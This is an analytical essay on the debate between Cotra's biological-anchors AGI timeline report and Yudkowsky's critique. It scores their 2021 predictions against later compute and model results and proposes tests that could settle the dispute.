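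This limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single one-in-a-trillion step after the first neurons would raise the ceiling by twelve orders of magnitude. Earlier unlikely steps matter much less, because a programmer can start with simulated neurons and skip the origin of life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't cripple the argument from evolution. That seems right for the period that Cotra's figure covers, though their evidence leaves room for a ceiling well above hers.

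### Who can use the bounds

The anchors are most useful as an upper bound for people who expect AI to take centuries. One commenter who agreed with Yudkowsky's basic argument said the anchors might help someone decide between this century and a thousand years from now, but not between 2030, 2050 and 2070. Karnofsky could accept much of this, since he also denies that the model gives a specific year. But he uses it to argue about 2036 and 2060, so the two still partly disagree.

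People have also tried to use biological figures as a floor. In the part of Yudkowsky's dialogue set in 1988, Humbali says that AGI is unlikely while the best supercomputers perform only ten million operations per second, and that it would be surprising not to have AGI once they perform 10^19. Yudkowsky rejects the floor because engineers might build AGI with less hardware than a brain. The ceiling of 10^19 also failed, since by Yudkowsky's figures ten of Google's pods could reach that speed in 2021, and AGI didn't follow. Humbali had guessed a speed without a method for turning it into a mind, so the ceiling lacked the first premise.

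Cotra's training figures can still answer the argument that AGI will arrive immediately because computers already match the brain's speed. But they don't show that an early date is wrong, so, as Karnofsky grants, someone who expects AI soon for other reasons needn't change their mind.

Many people seem to have used the report less selectively. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which it was the second most common source for people's AI timelines, after their own reasoning about AI.

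Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky recommends waiting for the upper bound before preparing. A reader told Karnofsky that even if people who predict early AI bear the burden of proof, it may shift to those who favour doing nothing once the question is how to prepare. Karnofsky agreed, and said he often acts as though transformative AI were 10 to 15 years away, although his median estimate was about 40 years, partly because he thinks his work would matter most if it came early. Yudkowsky recommends a policy that would work with no more than two years' warning.

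## Predictions made in 2021 and what would decide the dispute

Some of Yudkowsky's and Cotra's predictions can now be checked. AI has kept improving as developers used more compute, as Cotra's report assumed. Most forecasters now expect AGI well before her median date, as Yudkowsky did in 2021. But their main claims are about AI that doesn't exist yet, and both sides could say they had been right under some outcomes.

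### What each side committed itself to

Yudkowsky avoids naming years because he thinks it is bad for people's judgment. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he conceded only that his behaviour implied a median estimate for AGI well before 2050. He suspected that a model with the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with 2021 techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 was still hypothetical then, and OpenAI released it in March 2023.

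He also expected some big paradigm shifts if AGI took three decades. He thought AGI might use neural networks much like those of 2021 if it came in 2025, but he expected it to come by a route Cotra didn't know if it came in 2040. His example of a possible smaller shift was mixture-of-experts, though he didn't expect it to succeed. He said he wouldn't have mentioned it if he had thought it promising, because he didn't want to help AI arrive sooner.

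Cotra's report made predictions about the inputs to AI as well as the date.

| Prediction | Made by | Record by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run costs about $1 billion in 2025 | Cotra | Close |
| Compute requirement halves every two to three years | Cotra | Much too slow for language models |
| More compute keeps making AI more capable | Cotra | Correct so far |
| Transformative AI: 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 | Cotra | Not yet due |
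| Scaled-up GPT design levels off at about GPT-4 | Yudkowsky | Not tested as worded; later models are much better |
| Mixture-of-experts probably goes nowhere | Yudkowsky | Wrong, though the measured gain was modest |
| Big paradigm shifts if AGI takes decades | Yudkowsky | Not yet due |
| AGI median well before 2050 | Yudkowsky | Not yet due |

Yudkowsky proposed that anyone who claims to have a model that can date AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. Cotra's spending forecast does well on this test. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) compared it with forecasts by superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 they expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Cotra had predicted a higher cost for 2025 than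 they did for 2050.

Yudkowsky did slightly better than Cotra's colleague Paul Christiano on another near-term question. According to the same comment, Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that year. But giving twice Christiano's probability earns Yudkowsky only one more bit under logarithmic scoring, and the question did not involve biology.

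Another of Yudkowsky's predictions looks doubtful. He wrote that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish yet another biological estimate putting AGI 30 years away. On that pattern, a typical forecast made in 2026 would point to about 2056. Most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Crox got 2030 from Davidson's version of the biological model. If AGI is close, forecasters have noticed more signs of it than Yudkowsky expected.

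### Whether the GPT design levelled off

Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's prediction exactly as he worded it. No known model comes close to the 300 trillion parameters he described, and developers have changed how they design and train models since 2021.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a partial test. It was a conventional language model, without the extra training that teaches models to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates quoted in *Contra Alexander's half defence* put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at more than 10^26, at least five times as much. GPT-5 took only about 5 × 10^25, yet it scored higher than GPT-4.5 on the common scale that Ho and colleagues built from many tests. OpenAI therefore got a better model with half the compute or less by changing its training method.

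This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's prediction, because the 2021 recipe may have been giving smaller returns. It doesn't show that the recipe had stopped working, since a model can keep improving with scale while a newer kind of training improves it more efficiently. His guess about the level also looks wrong for neural networks in general. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes systems that can often complete very large software-engineering tasks if a program can easily check the result. Its author had expected AI to improve a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025 and now expects it to improve faster.

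In the same essay, Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come from a method as inefficient as gradient descent, if it came before researchers found something better. He did not claim that neural networks were close to their limits, and anyone who read his sentence that way in 2021 would have been badly misled.

### Training runs and the anchors

Cotra's assumptions imply that the largest training run of 2025 would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what $1 billion would buy at the price she expected, 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. This is very close to Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest known runs of that year, which trained xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

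Comparing a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with Cotra's anchors requires adjusting for better methods since 2020. Cotra gave each anchor its own rate of improvement, in a passage that a commenter reproduced under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The lifetime requirement halves every three and a half years, the short-horizon and genome requirements every three, and the others every two. The table shows how many times more compute developers would have needed in 2025, first at those rates and then at the threefold annual gain that Alexander takes from Epoch AI. The last column shows when developers would close the remaining gap if effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year.

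| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Shortfall in 2025, Cotra's rates | Shortfall in 2025, threefold gain a year | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 7 times | None | Already closed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 6,300 times | 80 times | About 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 1.9 million times | 25,000 times | About 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 11 million times | 250,000 times | About 2030 |
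| Long horizon | 10^38 | 35 billion times | 820 million times | About 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 35 trillion times | 820 billion times | 2036 or 2037 |

The last column shows when each target would be properly tested if recent growth continued. These dates are optimistic because they depend on developers continuing to multiply their spending and on methods improving at the same speed.

On the measured rate of progress, developers have passed only the lifetime anchor, without producing transformative AI. Cotra gave that anchor a weight of just 5%. The largest known runs of 2025 fell short of the short-horizon anchor by a factor of about 80, so the absence of transformative AI is not yet evidence against that anchor, although Alexander rules it out too.

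Cotra also limited how far better methods could ever reduce each requirement. She allowed a hundredfold reduction by 2100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and a thousandfold reduction for the genome and medium-horizon anchors. At a threefold gain a year, language models reached the hundredfold limit in a little over four years, and a thousandfold gain takes about six years and three months. Even at the rate implied by Gundlach and colleagues' lower count, about 2.1-fold a year, a hundredfold gain takes just over six years.

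This is probably the clearest failure in the report. To defend it, she would have to argue that improvements in language models carry over only partly to transformative AI, which was her original reason for choosing slow rates. Nobody can check this until somebody builds transformative AI.

The comparison stops in 2025. No comparable public estimate covers the closed models of 2026, so it is unclear how far the latest runs have narrowed the gaps. The figure for GPT-5 is also rough. *Contra Alexander's half defence* gives a breakdown from the AI model Claude, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training and between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP for later reinforcement learning, so the total could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This uncertainty is small compared with most of the gaps in the table, but it matters for the argument over what made GPT-5 better.

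### Whether reasoning models are a paradigm shift

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program rewards it for good answers. From 2024, developers used this method on a large scale to train reasoning models, which also use more computation each time they run.

*Contra Alexander's half defence* argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted. Each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, twenty times its estimated total, so a forecaster who watched only training compute would have expected much less progress.

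Alexander agrees that the length of tasks AI can do began growing faster around 2024, but he doesn't think the change was large enough to count as a paradigm shift or to explain much of Cotra's error. One estimate is that reasoning models gave the same gain as ten times more training compute. If so, they brought progress forward by about one year at the measured growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, or by two and a half years at the 2.5-fold rate that Cotra's assumptions imply. Her median was about twenty years later than many people's is now, so either figure would explain only a small part of the error.

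A commenter on *Contra Alexander's half defence* also doubts that the gain will last. He says running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, and reinforcement learning is between a thousand and a million times less efficient than ordinary training. He thinks developers made quick progress because they had used so little reinforcement learning before. If this is right, reasoning models gave a one-off boost and barely changed the long-term trend. But he gives no source for his efficiency range, and Redwood Research instead expects faster progress in 2026.

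Yudkowsky's essay offers two standards for a paradigm shift. Under the looser one, a small shift would upset Cotra's calculation if it cut compute requirements by more than half over two years. Reasoning models easily meet this standard, but so does the ordinary progress that Epoch AI measured, which cut compute requirements ninefold in two years. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't show whether a new paradigm has arrived or the old one is improving faster.

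His stricter standard comes from the shifts he lists. AI researchers once wrote a program to search through chess moves and simply ran it. Later they used large data sets without a huge training phase, and then they trained enormous networks by gradient descent. Each shift changed what researchers did with a computer. Reasoning models also change this, by moving some of the computation from training to use, but the change is smaller than any on his list because developers still start by training an enormous network by gradient descent.

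Whether a forecaster could have included the change in Cotra's model matters more than what the change is called. In hindsight, one can enter reasoning models as a tenfold gain. As Yudkowsky said, nobody in 2020 could have given the size or date of that gain, but a forecaster who allowed for faster average algorithmic progress would have come close without knowing what would cause it.

### The argument over the report's legacy

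In February 2026, Alexander judged that Cotra got the difficult parts right. She expected that more compute would make AI better and that researchers could measure better methods as a multiple of compute. He also credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and introducing the idea of time horizons. He argues that her forecast would still have looked good six years later if she had estimated compute growth and algorithmic progress correctly.

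Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, though he attributes it to quick success with deep learning rather than a new paradigm. He counts a forecast as a success if its structure holds up and one can identify the number that was wrong. He still calls the final answer wrong, and he admits that the weighted average of the anchors may have been close to the right value by luck.

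His case for the anchors themselves has a gap. The main thing that has held up since 2020 is the relation between compute and progress, and someone who had never heard of biological anchors could have predicted steady returns to compute from the record of earlier models. On the targets, he says only that they match how far AI has improved and "how far it subjectively feels like it still has to go". A feeling about the remaining distance can't show whether the target is 10^31 or 10^34 FLOP.

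*Contra Alexander's half defence* judges the report by its answer, arguing that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, and that the report probably made its readers' policies worse. It also points out that most of the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to nematodes. It argues that Cotra should have concluded from this that the figure had no bearing on how people evolved, and that leaving it in was a reason to distrust the rest of the report. This objection is stronger against the figure as an estimate than as an upper limit, because an upper limit may include a great deal of unnecessary computation.

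Both verdicts treat Cotra's date as already refuted because it differs from what people now expect, although AGI has not arrived. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* objected that Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which has a demanding definition, and that a median of about 2050 is still reasonable. His own median is about 2045. Current opinion is based on more evidence than opinion in 2020 was, but it could shift back.

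Yudkowsky started that discussion in December 2025, two months before Alexander's article. He wanted people from Open Philanthropy to challenge his belief that the foundation had funded and promoted bad forecasts. In the comments he called his 2021 critique clearly correct in retrospect. In his summary, he had told Cotra that neither of them knew when AGI would come, that her premises were false, and that if she insisted on hearing the direction of her error, her dates were too late.

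Kokotajlo defended the report there as the basis of his own work. He said he had changed each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, and suspected that people choose inputs to match an intuition they already have. Kokotajlo agreed that people often do this, but said that working with the model had changed his intuitions and that he uses models partly to express and refine them.

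Karnofsky now gives transformative AI a better than even chance by about 2031, well outside the range he found reasonable in 2021. He accepts that his old predictions may have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he knows of very few people who disagreed with him at the time and gave numbers that were about as specific as his and more accurate.

He also thinks a mediocre forecast can still support good decisions. A 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was enough for him to treat AI as urgent, and he spent time working out what Open Philanthropy should do if only three, five or ten years remained.

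Supporters of the report disagree about what went wrong with it. Alexander blames the slow rate of algorithmic progress it assumed. A researcher who knew Open Philanthropy's work told Yudkowsky that it mainly left out the help AI gives to AI research before becoming transformative. Davidson's 2023 model added that effect and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander doubts that it explains the error so far, since he thinks AI has barely begun to speed up its own development. The disagreement matters for the next few years because, if AI does start to accelerate AI research, even a forecast with corrected growth rates will put transformative AI too late.

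### Scoring the dates

Another commenter tried to reduce the argument over dates to a single test. He took Cotra's median of 2050 for transformative AI and guessed that it implied about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy without them. For Yudkowsky's date, he used two semi-serious statements. The first was a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, though Astral Codex Ten also notes that Yudkowsky didn't offer those odds entirely seriously. The second was a December 2022 tweet about whether children conceived then would live to see kindergarten, which the commenter read as a median of late 2028.

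He proposed that Yudkowsky did better if such an AI comes before 2037, and that Cotra did if it comes later. He gave it a 55% chance of coming by 2037, which put Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

The dividing year depends on how one measures an error. If errors are counted in years, it is the midpoint between 2029 and 2056, which is 2042 or 2043. If errors are counted in proportion to the wait from 2020, the two waits are 9 and 36 years, and the dividing point is √(9 × 36) = 18 years after 2020, or 2038. The commenter's year is close to 2038. An arrival in 2040 would favour Yudkowsky by the first measure and Cotra by the second.

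Yudkowsky rejects the exercise, saying that his answer was "I don't know". The commenter replied that Yudkowsky can't call people fools for expecting AGI in 2050 without implying that it will come much earlier. This seems fair as far as it goes. Yudkowsky could know that an argument is bad without having a date of his own, but he also said that Cotra's dates were too late.

Comparing probabilities would be better than comparing medians. Cotra gave roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Suppose a critic had given 50%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, if transformative AI arrives by then, the critic scores log2(50 ÷ 15), or about 1.7 bits, more than Cotra. If it doesn't, Cotra scores log2(85 ÷ 50), or about 0.8 bits, more than the critic. Either result would be modest evidence about who forecasts better, and much weaker evidence about whether brains are a useful guide to compute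 requirements.

One commenter in the same discussion cited Anthropic's public expectation of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027. He thinks Cotra deserves some credit for resisting forecasts like this if they prove far too early.

### What each outcome would show

AGI could arrive at a date that favours one side but through a method that favours the other. The table uses 2037 as the dividing year and assumes that people can agree on what counts as AGI.

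| Outcome | Whose date looks better | Whose view of the method looks better |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before 2037, from current methods with more compute | Yudkowsky's | Cotra's |
| AGI before 2037, from a new method with far less compute | Yudkowsky's | Yudkowsky's |
| AGI around 2050, from current methods with more compute | Cotra's | Cotra's |
| Current methods stall, then AGI around 2050 from a new method | Cotra's | Yudkowsky's |

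Many forecasters now expect the first outcome, and both sides would say it supported them. Cotra's supporters would say that compute produced AGI within her range and that one bad input made the date wrong. Yudkowsky had already said in 2021 that if AGI came in 2025 by a route researchers already knew, Cotra's model would still have been wrong. This outcome would test the anchors only if the two sides agreed in advance how to convert the compute used in the successful training run into the amount needed with 2020 methods. They would also need a narrower target than Cotra's whole range, which covers thirteen orders of magnitude even from the adjusted lifetime figure upwards. A result near 3 × 10^34 FLOP would support the medium-horizon anchor, but one of 10^29 would fall between the lifetime and short-horizon figures and support neither very well.

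AGI from a new method would best support Yudkowsky's position, especially if the method learned very differently from current networks. But the amount of compute matters here too. If a brain-like AI used 10^24 FLOP to learn to match a person, the total would equal the unadjusted lifetime anchor, and defenders of biological figures could claim a success. The result would count clearly against all the anchors only if the total were much lower, such as 10^22 FLOP, which is about four months of a brain's computation at Carlsmith's central rate. Karnofsky could accept even that result, because a method that needs less compute and works early is consistent with his upper bound.

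The third outcome, in which AGI arrives around 2050 on the compute Cotra expected, would favour her most. But at recent growth rates, developers would reach her medium-horizon figure in about 2030. For AGI to take until 2050, spending or progress in methods would have to slow a great deal while more compute still improved results.

In a stall, AI would stop improving while compute kept growing. For example, developers might increase training compute from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP and see almost no gain on hard tasks. Yudkowsky could say that the design's performance had levelled off, though later and at a higher level than he guessed. Cotra could reply that the models were still learning from short examples and that her longer horizons already allowed for this. To answer her, developers would have to train on tasks that take hours or days to judge and still see no improvement. They would also have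 to rule out a shortage of good data, which neither theory requires.

If a stall delayed AGI until about 2050, Cotra's date would be about right, but for a reason her model left out. Yudkowsky could answer with a point he has already made, that someone who spreads bets widely enough may be right by coincidence. He would have to apply the same rule to himself if AGI came early through methods he expected to fail.

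If nobody has built transformative AI by 2060, both sides will have expected it too early. Yudkowsky's implied median would be off by more than Cotra's, and Karnofsky's upper bound would begin to look unreliable. The knowledge bottleneck would look more serious than even Yudkowsky thought.

### Tests that don't require AGI

Yudkowsky's challenge to rerun old methods with modern compute could give an answer sooner. By his reading of Cotra's rate, researchers using only 2006 techniques should match any 2021 result with about fifty times the compute, but he expects them to fail.

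A smaller version would train an LSTM, the network design that preceded the transformer, at the scale of a modern language model. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small networks to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At the 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a run that size would cost about $130,000, not including software preparation and tuning. A well-funded research group could therefore afford a direct measurement.

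Whether the LSTM kept improving with more compute would matter more than the size of the gap. If it kept improving but needed a thousand times as much compute, knowledge would still act like a multiplier, though a much larger one than Cotra assumed. If it stopped improving, no amount of compute would make up for the missing idea, and Yudkowsky would have the stronger argument. Cotra could still defend her definition of the requirement, since she imagines a well-funded team free to invent new methods. The people running the test would have to specify beforehand which changes the researchers may make.

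The researcher who blamed the omission of AI's help with research also suggested a test of the biological part. He thinks the anchors depend on the claim that, at any given time, human designs fall short of natural ones by about the same factor in many different fields. He finds this claim surprising and poorly supported, but still considers the method better than the alternatives people have tried. To test the claim, he would first set the rules for choosing what to measure, then compare many more devices with their natural counterparts, and repeat the comparison for years such as 1950 and 2000.

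If the claim is right, devices in different fields should improve at similar rates on the chosen measures, and the gap between devices and their natural counterparts at each date should be similar across fields. Cotra could then use the 2020 gap to estimate how a neural network of that year compares with a brain. If dialysis machines, cameras and solar panels instead improved relative to their natural counterparts at unrelated rates, she could infer almost nothing about neural networks from their average gap in 2020. That would be direct evidence for Yudkowsky's charge that brains and machines are too different to compare, regardless of when AGI arrives.
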